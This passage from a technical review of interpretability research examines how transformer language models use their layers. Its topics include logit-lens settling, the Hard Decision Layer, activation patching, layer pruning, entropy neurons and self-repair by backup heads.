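However, an untrained GPT-2 XL with random weights also settled its first four tokens in order. A simpler explanation that would cover both models is that the highest few scores in a large vocabulary tend to be further apart than the scores below them, so small additions by later layers are more likely to swap the fourth and fifth tokens than the first and second. If so, the model would not need to do anything in sequence to produce this order.

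They also tested the switch with a patch, using two positions in the same text where GPT-2 XL predicted the same token but the prediction settled at different layers. For example, "artist" settled at layer 25 after the word "wanted" and at layer 40 after "the". They inserted the layer 25 state from the first position into the run for the second, as the input to layer 26. In a high percentage of such cases, the shared prediction then settled at the layer that received the state. States from before the settling layer almost never had this effect.

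This result doesn't require a switch either. "Artist" already ranked first in the inserted state, and the later layers had kept it there in the original run. They would probably do so again in the same text with the same final prediction. An earlier state couldn't make the word settle immediately because "artist" did not yet rank first in it.

Knowing when a token takes a lasting lead may still be useful. When GPT-2 XL's top-ranked token was wrong, the second-ranked token was right 32 percent of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the output, and 17 percent if it settled only in the last layer. An early-exit rule based on the classifier predicted the next word correctly 40.0 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 and 35.9 percent for two existing rules, and skipped more layers.

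### The Hard Decision Layer

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, claim that models commit to multiple-choice answers at one particular layer. They tested instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on four datasets, using 100 questions from each and four options per question. At every layer, they ranked the letters A to D by their scores under the logit lens. The Hard Decision Layer is the one that most improves the average rank of the option the model finally chooses:

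```
Hard Decision Layer = layer l with the largest value of
    [average rank after layer l-1] - [average rank after layer l]
```

An average rank of 1 means the model's eventual choice ranks first on every question, and random ordering gives an average of 2.5. The table shows the results on everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) for all four models and on graduate-level science (SuperGPQA) for two of them.

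| Model and dataset | Layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy | Average rank at the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, CommonsenseQA | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CommonsenseQA | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% | 1.52 |
| Granite 3.3 2B, CommonsenseQA | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% | 1.73 |
| Mistral 7B, CommonsenseQA | 20 of 32 | 45% | 68% | 76% | 1.36 |
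| Qwen3 4B, SuperGPQA | 25 of 36 | 24% | 40% | 41% | 1.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SuperGPQA | 23 of 32 | 29% | 41% | 32% | 1.58 |

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal report that every model has a layer that improves the average rank most. By definition, such a layer exists whenever the average rank improves at all, so the important questions are how large the improvement is, whether it falls at the same layer on other datasets, and how much changes in later layers.

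Qwen's results fit the claim well. The layer was 25 on all four datasets, accuracy before it was between 23 and 31 percent, and later layers changed accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. Llama's results fit less well, because accuracy on three datasets rose by another 14 to 17 points after layer 18. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Llama's final answer had an average rank of 1.97 at layer 18, so the answer was not yet settled on most of those questions.

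A model's layer is not always fixed. On SuperGPQA, Llama's moved from 18 to 23 and Granite's from 32 to 33. Llama's accuracy on this dataset then fell from 41 to 32 percent by the end of the network, though with 100 questions a difference of this size could be chance. After fine-tuning on similar questions, Llama's layer was 18 again. Mistral's accuracy started at 38 percent on one dataset and 45 percent on another, rather than near chance.

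The accuracy columns are also ambiguous. One caption in the paper describes them as averages over all layers before or after the Hard Decision Layer, and another as values at single layers. If they are averages, Llama's later gains may be partly due to a gradual rise in accuracy in the layers just above 18.

### Commitment or readability

A jump in the logit lens at some layer may mean that the model determines its answer there, or that it determined the answer earlier and this layer only converts it into a form the lens can decode. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal ran no patching experiments, so their data are consistent with both explanations.

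Several of their results would fit the second explanation. The layer hardly moved when they fine-tuned the models or used three or five options instead of four. They take this stability as a sign that the models have a layer dedicated to choosing among options, but the results would look the same if answers became readable at a fixed depth. Qwen's top token also tended to stabilise around layer 25 when it wrote out solutions to mathematical word problems, which had no options to choose from.

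*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect on another task. Models from five families read short stories about relatives and had to name a relationship, such as "daughter". In every model, words for relatives became readable with the logit lens at about two thirds of the network's depth. The exact depth differed between model families but was consistent within each, with Qwen 2.5 the latest. This suggests that training determines when states line up with the unembedding, separately from when the model works out the answer.

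In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) ran the best test of the two explanations, using both patching and vocabulary readouts on the same multiple-choice questions. Their simplest task stated that corn is yellow, asked what colour corn is, and listed four colours. In the counterfactual prompt, the correct colour had a different letter. They replaced the state at the last position in one run with the state at that position in the other.

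When Wiegreffe and colleagues patched layer 24 of Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, the answer switched to the other prompt's letter, and later layers did not undo the switch. Patches in lower layers didn't change the predicted letter. But the readout's score for the chosen letter rose most at layers 26 and 29, after the layer where the patch switched the answer. They suggest that a model needs a few layers to map the information in a state to scores for particular tokens. They located the choice mainly in the attention sublayers of a few middle layers.

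Unusual labels show this conversion more clearly. When the options were Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen 2.5 1.5B first gave high scores to A, B, C and D, and switched to the letters in the prompt only in later layers. A readout that tracks only the permitted labels would miss a choice that the model still represents in another form. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that a middle layer might favour "b" or "second" over "B". With Roman numerals as labels, Qwen's accuracy rose from 57 percent after layer 25 to a final 77 percent, a much larger late gain than with letters.

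The Hard Decision Layer is therefore probably a poor guide to where a model's answer becomes fixed. In Qwen, the answer rarely changes above layer 25, but it may be settled several layers earlier. In Llama, the answer still changes too often after layer 18 to be considered settled there.

### When the decision transfers

Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, looked for the layers where a model determines whether a sentence describes an expected outcome or a surprising one. After "John studied hard, so he was", the natural word is "able", while after "John studied hard, yet he was" it is "unable". A verb with the opposite implication reverses the answers, as in "She breaks rules, so she was unable to join the team". They gave the model four solved examples and asked it for the missing word. They mainly tested Llama 3 8B Instruct and used Mistral 7B Instruct for comparison.

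One experiment patched Llama's states between matched sentences, one with "so" and the other with "yet". Replacing the state at that word flipped the model's answer only in the early to middle layers. Replacing the state at the last position had little effect in the lower layers but flipped the answer from around layer 15 of 32. By then, the last position evidently held enough information about the relation between the clauses to determine the answer.

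The last position's state still carries the decision in the upper layers, since replacing that position's final state with the one from another run always gives the other run's answer. Bhattacharyya and Wein conclude that higher layers only pass the decision on, and that swapping their activations can't reverse the output. This can't be true of the last position's whole state and is plausible only for the output of a single attention sublayer. Swapping that output altered the answer in the later middle layers but had little effect above them, which shows that attention in the upper layers adds little to this decision.

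Information about the answer becomes decodable before layer 15. Linear probes on individual attention heads at the last position could often predict "able" or "unable" from just after layer 11, and probes on several heads in layers 13 and 14 were almost perfectly accurate. Whatever the correct answer was, the attention outputs of layers 2, 3, 8, 10 and 12 tended to be biased towards "unable", and those of layers 6, 7, 15 and 22 were mostly biased towards "able". A lens readout partway through these layers could therefore reflect the most recent layer's bias as much as the content of the sentence.

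The test set had only 30 hand-checked items, with just two answers for the model to choose from, so layer 15 isn't a general threshold. But in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, multiple-choice answers became readable three layers later, at layer 18. This gap resembles the delay in Olmo, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

### Do harder problems settle later?

If a model needs more steps for a harder problem, it might settle on the answer at a higher layer. Csordás and colleagues found no sign that models use more of their depth on harder problems. Curth and colleagues argue that earlier measurements were too coarse to detect such an effect, because they averaged over many tokens and defined difficulty loosely. Curth and colleagues instead use short stories about families and define difficulty as the number of family relations the model has to combine. A story with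 two relations might be "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth", followed by "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" for the model to complete. The answer is always one token, and the main tests used stories with 2 to 10 relations.

In several larger models, including Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the correct answer began to appear in the readout several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, and they also did poorly on the task. One large model, Phi-4-Reasoning, gave the right answer to up to half of the 10-relation stories at intermediate layers but only 10 percent at the final layer, where it often produced a blank line to fill in. Curth and colleagues suspect this happened because the prompt was not in a chat format.

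The patching tests changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", and measured how well a state from the original story restored the original answer. In longer stories, information began leaving the changed word and reaching the last position at lower layers. So the models used more layers to combine relations, partly by starting earlier as well as finishing later. In a second set of stories with more varied relations, information again left the changed word earlier but did not reach the last position earlier. Each test used at most 30 examples.

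The pattern was clearer after Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. When training could change every weight, the right answer appeared in the readout at a later layer for harder stories, especially in larger models. When training made only limited changes to the attention matrices, the answer appeared at about the same depth regardless of difficulty, though the patches showed that these models also used more layers to combine information in longer stories.

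The fully retrained models lost their general ability to predict text and did worse on stories with 11 to 15 relations, while the models with limited changes kept that ability and handled these stories better. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model that uses all its layers on the longest training stories has none left for longer ones. Ordinary language models may divide the work among their layers differently because they need some layers for other tasks.

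## What do the later layers still change?

In Olmo 7B, a patch at layer 24 of 32 switched the answer to a multiple-choice question, and the later layers did not switch it back. This result might suggest that the model doesn't need its last eight layers. Researchers test such ideas by removing or reordering layers. Skipping or deleting a layer passes its input on unchanged, so the layer adds nothing to the running sum. Pruning removes layers permanently, usually several at once, to make a model smaller and faster. Swapping two neighbouring layers keeps both but changes the input each receives.

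### Deleting and swapping single layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) took eight GPT-2 and Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and tested the effects of deleting each layer in turn and swapping each pair of neighbouring layers. On ordinary text, 72 to 95 percent of the models' top predictions stayed the same. The first layer was an exception, because without it the models spread their probability very thinly over the vocabulary. In Pythia, swapping the last two layers did similar damage. Between the first and last layers, swapping did less harm than deleting, so a middle layer apparently still helps when it runs one step too early or too late.

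At the lower end of that range, removing one layer changes more than a quarter of the predictions, and many of the unchanged predictions are probably easy ones, such as "the". A small effect from removing a layer also doesn't prove that the layer did little, because later layers may make up for its absence.

Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements into a hypothesis of four stages:

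| Stage | What the layers do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join neighbouring tokens into words and names | Deleting the first layer ruins the output, and early attention favours the previous five tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up information about the context | Earlier studies could decode and patch more here, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the output |
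| Prediction ensembling | Turn this information into candidate tokens | From about halfway, neurons that promote particular tokens appear, and the lens moves towards the output |
| Residual sharpening | Remove candidates and adjust confidence | In the last layers, neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

They stress that the stages overlap and that averages over many tokens may hide different paths for different kinds of token. The models are also small and old by current standards.

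### How much each layer adds

Csordás and colleagues examined the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, mainly Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. Most of their results come from only ten problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems. They first compared what each layer adds with the state it receives, both in length and in direction:

```
c(l,t)        = h(l,t) - h(l-1,t) = a(l,t) + m(l,t)
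relative size = |c(l,t)| / |h(l-1,t)|
cosine        = c(l,t) · h(l-1,t) / ( |c(l,t)| × |h(l-1,t)| )
```

A cosine near zero means the layer adds a vector at right angles to the existing state, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as writing new information. They interpret a negative cosine as erasing existing information and a positive one as strengthening it.

In Llama 3.1 70B, the size of the layers' updates relative to the existing state was fairly steady in the first half of the network, then dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention. It rose again in the last few layers. The cosine between the updates and the state was near zero in the first layer, mostly positive for a while, and then mostly negative until around the middle, where it switched abruptly to positive. The upper half therefore seems to make small adjustments that mostly reinforce the existing state.

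The cosine is a crude summary. Csordás and colleagues point out that if a layer strengthens one feature and adds another, the new one will not show up in the cosine. A small contribution can also have a large effect on the output. In Llama 3.1 405B, a state has 16,384 entries, so RMSNorm gives it a length of √16,384 = 128 before the learned scale is applied. Suppose the unembedding vector for "Rome" minus the one for "Paris" has length 1. If the last layer's contribution points exactly along that difference and is 5 percent as long as the state, it raises the logit of "Rome" relative to "Paris" by about 0.05 × 128 = 6.4. That is enough to take "Rome" from a hundred times less likely than "Paris" to about six times more likely.

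### The current token and future tokens

To measure a layer's effects directly, Csordás and colleagues ran the model normally, ran it again with layer s skipped, and compared what every later layer added in the two runs:

```
change in layer l  = |c(l,t) - c'(l,t)| / |c(l,t)|     for l > s
change in output   = |y(t) - y'(t)|
```

The prime marks values from the run with the skipped layer, and y(t) is the vector of next-token probabilities at position t. If a later layer normally adds (3, 4), which has length 5, and adds (3, 3) after the skip, its contribution has changed by 1/5, or 20 percent.

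Skipping a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B strongly changed what later layers added. Skipping one in the second half affected later layers much less, but it changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the upper layers are important but work mostly independently of one another. Each seems to adjust the prediction using information that the state already contains.

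Skipping a layer has little effect on the layers after it partly because the skipped layer's own contribution is small. If that layer would have changed the state by only 5 percent, the next layers still receive almost the same input, so the two findings are not independent evidence.

Csordás and colleagues report the largest effect over all positions and prompts, because the model may need some late layers only rarely. This makes the low values for the effect on later layers more convincing, at least for these ten problems, since no position showed a large effect. But it may exaggerate the effect on the output, because at least one prediction among all the tokens of ten problems is likely to be a near tie that a slight disturbance can change. The claim that upper layers matter as much as lower ones for the prediction is therefore less well supported than the claim that later layers hardly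 depend on upper ones.

In a second version of the test, they skipped a layer only up to a randomly chosen position and measured the effects only at later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model now had little effect on the predictions at those positions, and almost no effect on the computations there, except for some layers at the very top.

A layer's influence on later positions must decline somewhat with depth, because a layer near the top has few layers above it that could carry its results to those positions. But in the experiment, the influence had mostly disappeared by the middle of the network, where dozens of layers remained that could still use the information. The logit lens began to agree with the final output at about the same depth, which fits the idea that the upper half works mainly on the current prediction.

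This test also keeps the text fixed. When a model generates text, a late layer can change which token the decoder chooses, and that token affects the tokens that follow. The late layers may therefore influence future tokens a great deal, even if attention carries little of their output to later positions.

### Harder problems and other models

Csordás and colleagues also asked whether harder problems make more use of the upper layers. They took each layer's average effect e(l) on later layers at future tokens and computed the average depth of these effects:

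```
depth score = sum over l of l × e(l) / [sum over l of e(l)]
```

The score is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's effect, so more influence in the top layer raises it. If three layers have effects of 3, 2 and 1, the score is (1×3 + 2×2 + 3×1)/6 = 1.67. In tests with 20 examples at each level, the score did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems or the number of steps in factual questions. But it largely leaves out computation that matters only for the current prediction. Curth and colleagues later found that some models used more layers for this kind of computation when stories were longer.

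In another test, they replaced one token's state with an average state and checked whether the answer changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the state of every number in an arithmetic problem affected the answer until about the middle of the network, and the later steps of the calculation did not use higher layers than the earlier steps. This agrees with the evidence that all the numbers in a sum reach Llama 3 8B's last position at about the same depth, halfway up the network.

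Qwen 3 fits the pattern less well. Contributions and effects fell less in its later layers, and token states stayed important through more layers. The 32-billion-parameter model differed most. It used all its layers, and the early ones contributed less than the late ones. Layers up to about 40 seemed to work separately at each position, and a single layer then moved most of the accumulated information to later tokens. So at least one recent model does not build up information only in its first half.

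Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated many of the tests on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They compared these models with versions that DeepSeek had trained to write long chains of reasoning. They also proposed three ways to locate the point where a model switches from building information to refining its prediction. The table gives this point as a share of the network's depth for the 32-billion-parameter models.

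| Measure | Base model, easy text | Base model, competition maths | Reasoning model, competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine changes from negative to positive | 69% | 73% | 73% |
| Lens's KL divergence falls below half its maximum | 95% | 94% | 91% |
| Lens shares over 30% of its top five tokens with the output | 97% | 95% | 92% |

The reasoning model's turning point came no later than the base model's, and competition maths did not delay it. Hu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models do better by writing out more steps, not by doing deeper computation for each token. The table supports this only roughly, because the measures put the turning point anywhere from two thirds of the way up the layers to just below the top. Hu and colleagues call their lens measures somewhat unstable, and one small model's turning point moved from layer 20 on one dataset to layer 1 on another.

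The pattern also appears in protein models. Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, skipped layers in seven families of these models and found that skipping later layers usually had weak effects on other positions. ESM3, which also takes in protein structure, was an exception, with the weakest effects mainly from skipping early layers.

### Pruning: choosing an answer and writing one

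If the upper layers change little, it should be possible to remove many of them. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for the block of n layers that turned the last position's state through the smallest angle:

```
distance = arccos( cosine between h(l,T) and h(l+n,T) ) / π
```

The distance is 0 if the two states point in the same direction and 0.5 if they are at right angles. Gromov and colleagues averaged this distance over many texts, removed the block with the smallest distance, and then usually fine-tuned the model briefly to repair the mismatch between the layers on either side of the gap. The smallest distances were mostly in the upper layers, but blocks that included the last layer had some of the largest.

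Gromov and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B kept nearly all its accuracy on the MMLU exam questions until they had removed roughly half of its layers, after which its accuracy fell abruptly to the level of guessing. Other models fell sooner, at about 35 percent of layers removed for Mistral 7B, 25 percent for Phi-2 and 20 percent for an older generation of Qwen models. By contrast, the error in predicting ordinary text rose slowly and steadily with every layer removed. Accuracy on the GSM8K math problems dropped with any amount of pruning.

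A multiple-choice test may hide losses in next-token prediction. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and scored their answers to the same MMLU questions in different ways. When they compared the probabilities of the given options, only removing the earliest layers lowered accuracy much. When the model had to write its answer, removing middle and upper layers also lowered accuracy substantially. Writing an answer may require more reasoning, as Song and colleagues suggest, but a damaged model may also rank the right option highest and fail to write it in the expected form.

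Removing certain single layers from Qwen3 8B lowered its GSM8K accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. One of these was layer 35, the last of the model's 36 layers (counting from zero). Removing the last layer damages many models, so this result is weak evidence about the upper layers in general.

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) used 200 short sums, such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", for which the model had to produce only the first token of the answer. Removing a single layer near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B greatly reduced accuracy. This is strong evidence that pruning can damage the calculation itself, since errors could not accumulate over a long answer. In word problems, arithmetic errors appeared when they removed middle layers from Llama but deeper ones from Qwen 2.5 7B, so the critical depth depends on the model.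 Some of Llama's upper layers were almost dispensable even on GSM8K.

After a Llama model lost a quarter of its layers and was fine-tuned, it kept about 90 percent of its original score on multiple-choice tasks and 63 percent on tasks that required writing. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because a model that guesses still gets many multiple-choice questions right but almost no word problems. But the losses on word problems are also hard to reverse, which scoring does not explain. Shrestha and colleagues retrained pruned models on solutions that the original models had written for GSM8K's training problems. Llama's score rose from 0.9 to at most 51.5 percent, compared with 79.3 percent before pruning, and Qwen's rose from 2.1 to 65.2 percent, compared with 89.4 percent.

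Reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before answering, are more fragile still. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, tested two of them on AIME24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, and two other difficult benchmarks. They removed one to three layers and varied how many tokens the models could spend on reasoning, from 512 to 8,192. With one layer missing, Qwen3 8B still benefited from longer reasoning. With two or three missing, accuracy dropped sharply and extra tokens hardly helped. The smaller s1.1-7B lost much of the benefit after a single removal. (The paper's introduction says that one missing layer also makes Qwen3's AIME24 score collapse, which is hard to square with its main results.)

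The pruned models often repeated themselves. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as looping if it repeated the same sequence of 30 tokens at least ten times. One pruning method raised the share of looping answers in Qwen3 from 10 to 40 percent after one removal and to 100 percent after two, but a method that merges layers did not increase looping in Qwen3. Fine-tuning almost eliminated the loops but did not fully restore accuracy, so repetition can't be the only problem.

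Removing a layer may damage long answers more than short ones because each additional token is another chance for an error. Suppose the removal causes a harmful change in one token out of a thousand. The chance that an answer contains at least one such change is then 0.3 percent for three tokens and 99.3 percent for 5,000. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them, so the real effect should be smaller. Even so, a layer that only refines individual predictions could be essential for a long proof.

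### Suppressing candidates and setting confidence

Lad and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix to find which tokens the neuron promotes or suppresses. Prediction neurons strongly promote a few tokens, and suppression neurons strongly suppress a few. Prediction neurons became common from about the middle of the network and peaked at around 85 percent of its depth. Suppression neurons were densest in the last few layers.

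No single neuron seems to determine a prediction. A classifier using several prediction neurons predicted whether the next token would be "-ing" more accurately than a classifier using any one neuron, and sometimes more accurately than the model itself. This supports the idea that many components contribute to a prediction, though a classifier can combine neurons in ways that the model does not.

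Late layers can also change the model's confidence while barely changing the order of the candidates. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how entropy neurons in the last layer do this. (Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability.) These neurons have long output vectors in directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero, so they have little direct effect on any logit. But they make the final state longer, so the final normalisation divides it by a larger number, which shrinks all the logits together.

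For example, suppose the final state has length 4 and gives three tokens logits of 4, 2 and 0. An entropy neuron adds a vector of length 3 at right angles to the state, in a direction that the unembedding ignores. The new length is √(4² + 3²) = 5, so the logits shrink to four fifths of their former values:

| | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Without the neuron | 4, 2, 0 | 87%, 12%, 2% |
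| With the neuron | 3.2, 1.6, 0 | 80%, 16%, 3% |

A decoder that always chooses the most probable token would make the same choice in both cases, but one that samples would choose the other tokens more often.

To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed neurons in GPT-2 Small at their average activation, once letting the normalisation divisor change in response and once holding it constant. Holding it constant made the effect on the model's prediction error much smaller for six entropy neurons, but left it about the same for 100 random neurons. Direct logit attribution also holds the divisor constant, so it would miss most of the effect of some entropy neurons. The researchers found similar neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2 7B.

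They also found token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is. These move the prediction towards or away from the overall token frequencies, which are a reasonable guess when the context gives little information. On repeated text, entropy neurons made the model less sure that the repetition would continue. This slightly increases the loss on correct predictions but reduces it on confident errors.

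### When later layers replace a correct answer

Suppression can also remove the right answer. Lad and colleagues note that some models switch from a correct token to a wrong one in their final layers, and that pruning or simplifying those layers can then improve performance. *In-Context Fixation* provides the clearest example so far, in which Llama 3.2 1B lost the correct label in its upper layers when the examples in the prompt had misleading labels.

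After a series of wrong labels, another wrong label is a plausible continuation, so in such cases the late layers may improve the prediction of the text while making the answer false. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the model also lost many correct answers when the labels were not misleading. The early correct answers may also be partly an artefact of the logit lens.

### Why later layers contribute less

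The residual stream makes it harder for later layers to have a large relative effect. Normalisation gives every sublayer an input of similar size, so before training, sublayer outputs have similar lengths, while their running sum keeps growing. If every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the current state, the state has length 2 after four layers, and the next layer's vector is half as long as the state. After 64 layers the state has length 8, and the next vector is only an eighth as long. Training could compensate by giving later layers larger weights, but Csordás and colleagues point out that weight decay discourages this.

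*Void in Language Models* (2025) summarises a 2025 account called the Curse of Depth, in which pre-normalisation can let the variance of the states grow exponentially with depth. A given change has less effect on the normalised input of the next sublayers when the state is larger, but the residual stream still passes the change on in full. A deep layer's output then responds to its input almost as if the layer were absent, and the layer contributes little to training.

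Growth of the residual stream can explain a gradual decline, but Llama 3.1 70B showed an abrupt one near the middle. The increase in the last few layers also shows that training can produce large contributions at the top, so this growth is probably only part of the reason. Another part may be that layers near the top have fewer layers above them to use their results, which makes them a natural place for work that concerns only the current token.

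### Is the upper half wasted?

It seems wasteful to Csordás and colleagues for a model to spend half its layers on fine adjustments to a probability distribution, since usually only the top few tokens matter. To see whether extra layers perform new kinds of computation, they trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the 14B model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. This suggests that the larger model spreads similar computation over more layers, although they tested only one pair of models and a linear map could miss important differences.

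The pruning results show that upper layers are often useful, but not whether models use them efficiently. A shallower model might learn to do the same work, even when a trained model depends on a layer and limited fine-tuning can't repair the damage from removing it. Shrestha and colleagues also tested a Llama model that its developers had cut to half its depth and retrained on about 94 billion tokens. After further fine-tuning, it solved only 23.9 percent of GSM8K problems, about half the score of the comparison model. This is better evidence that depth matters, but the developers had removed far more than a few late layers.

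Csordás and colleagues compared 132 base models and found that deeper ones performed better, even after controlling for width. They did not control for the amount of training data, so depth may explain only part of the difference.

The training task may partly determine how models use their layers. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on maths problems, to predict either the whole text or only the answers. The models trained to predict only the answers used more of their layers to work them out, perhaps because they didn't need capacity to model unpredictable text. The effect was stronger in a design that reuses the same weights at different depths, which lets a later step apply what an earlier one has learned. On longer multiplication and division problems than those in training, training to predict only the answers raised that design's accuracy from 36 to 63 percent,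 and an ordinary transformer's from 41 to 48 percent.

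## Can a prediction be traced to particular layers?

It is hard to attribute a prediction to particular layers, partly because later layers make up for a missing one (self-repair). Models can also compute the same fact with different sets of layers, and editing a fact often works in layers where causal tracing doesn't find it.

### Backup heads

*Interpretability in the Wild* describes an early case of self-repair in GPT-2 Small. On the Mary and John task, where the right answer is "Mary", three late attention heads copy that name to the last position. The researchers removed all three at once by replacing their outputs with averages over similar sentences that used unrelated names. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5 percent.

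After the removal, other heads contributed directly to the right answer. The researchers selected the eight strongest and called them Backup Name Mover Heads. In the intact model, four of these behaved much like the three main heads, two copied both names equally, and two mostly copied "John".

A list of important heads can therefore describe the normal run correctly and still fail to predict what happens when some of them are missing. To test for this, the researchers removed the same heads K from the model M and from their proposed circuit C, and compared the logit differences F:

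```
incompleteness = | F(C without K) - F(M without K) |
```

Suppose a model has two identical circuits and either is enough to produce the answer. An account that includes only one matches the model until someone removes that circuit. The circuit in the paper has 26 heads and produced 87 percent of the model's logit difference of 3.56. But when the researchers searched for sets of heads whose removal would best expose differences between the circuit and the model, they found some for which the two differed by up to 3.09.

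### How repair hides an important layer

Two common measures of a component's importance are its direct effect and its total effect. The direct effect is what the component adds to the logit without going through later components, as in direct logit attribution. The total effect is how much the logit changes when researchers remove the component and let later components respond. This table shows invented contributions to the "Rome" logit minus the "Paris" logit at the last position of an eight-layer model, before and after removing layer 5's attention output.

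| | Intact model | Layer 5 attention removed |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 attention | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Layer 5 attention | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Layer 6 attention | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Layer 7 feed-forward | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Everything else | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Extra from the final normalisation | – | 0.3 |
| Logit difference | 3.2 | 2.8 |

Layer 5 has a direct effect of 3.0, but removing it causes a net loss of only 0.4. Layer 6 partly compensates, adding 1.5. Layer 7 had been counteracting layer 5 and now has less to counteract, which adds 0.8. The state is also shorter without layer 5's contribution, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number, which adds 0.3. If nothing compensates for the removal of layer 4, the net loss is 0.6. By this test, layer 4 appears more important than layer 5, although its direct effect is only a fifth as large.

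### How much of the lost effect returns

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one attention sublayer at a time from a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model with 32 layers, replacing the sublayer's output with its output from other prompts. They used 1,209 factual prompts. For most prompts and layers, the sublayer's direct effect was larger than the total effect of removing it. They had expected the total effect to be at least as large, since removing a sublayer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

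In one example, removing the attention output of layer 18 made the attention output of layer 20 contribute much more, while other attention sublayers hardly changed. Late feed-forward sublayers normally lowered the logit of the most likely token, but did so less when an attention sublayer promoting that token was removed. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. By layer 23, the feed-forward sublayers accounted for almost all the response.

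Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text instead of whole sublayers on factual prompts. They define self-repair as

```
self-repair = change in logit - change in the head's direct effect
```

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, especially for heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the self-repair was larger than the head's direct effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

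Some of this repair needs no other head or neuron. If S is the divisor in the final normalisation before the removal and S′ the divisor after it, then for a head that affects only the final state

```
change in logit = (S/S' - 1) × original logit
                + (S/S') × change in the head's direct effect
```

A head that promotes the right token often points in a similar direction to the rest of the state, so removing it tends to shorten the state and make the divisor S′ smaller than S. With S/S′ = 1.02 and an original logit of 10, the first term restores 0.2, which is a fifth of the drop caused by removing a head with a direct effect of 1. Replacing a head's output with zeros makes this problem worse. When Rushing and Nanda did this to one head in Pythia 160M, the divisor shrank on every token tested, compared with 91 percent of tokens when they inserted the head's output from unrelated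 text.

The paper estimates the contribution of normalisation at about 30 percent, but this figure is rough. It covers only the 2 percent of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, and the paper limits each token's value to between 0 and 100 percent. The paper also calls the figure a share of the head's direct effect in some places and a share of the self-repair in others, and these differ a great deal when repair is incomplete. For example, if later components and normalisation together restore 60 percent of a head's effect, then 30 percent of the effect is half of the repair.

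It is unclear why models repair themselves. *Interpretability in the Wild* suggested dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But the Chinchilla model also repairs itself and was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many components each reduce whatever error remains in the current prediction. If an earlier head hasn't copied the name, the signal that a name is needed is still in the residual stream, and a later head responds to it. As evidence, they point out that the backup heads also copy names in the intact model on other texts. But they note that some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, do not seem to have backups.

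### Neighbouring layers in a normal run

Later layers also counteract earlier ones in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the same state, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, the vectors from neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, mainly in the first two thirds of the network. If the two vectors are equally long, the second layer removes about a fifth of what the first one added. Layers further apart mostly added vectors at right angles to each other or in similar directions.

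This correction is absent at the start of training and develops during pretraining. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Part of what looks like self-repair may therefore be the next layer's correction disappearing along with the contribution it was correcting.

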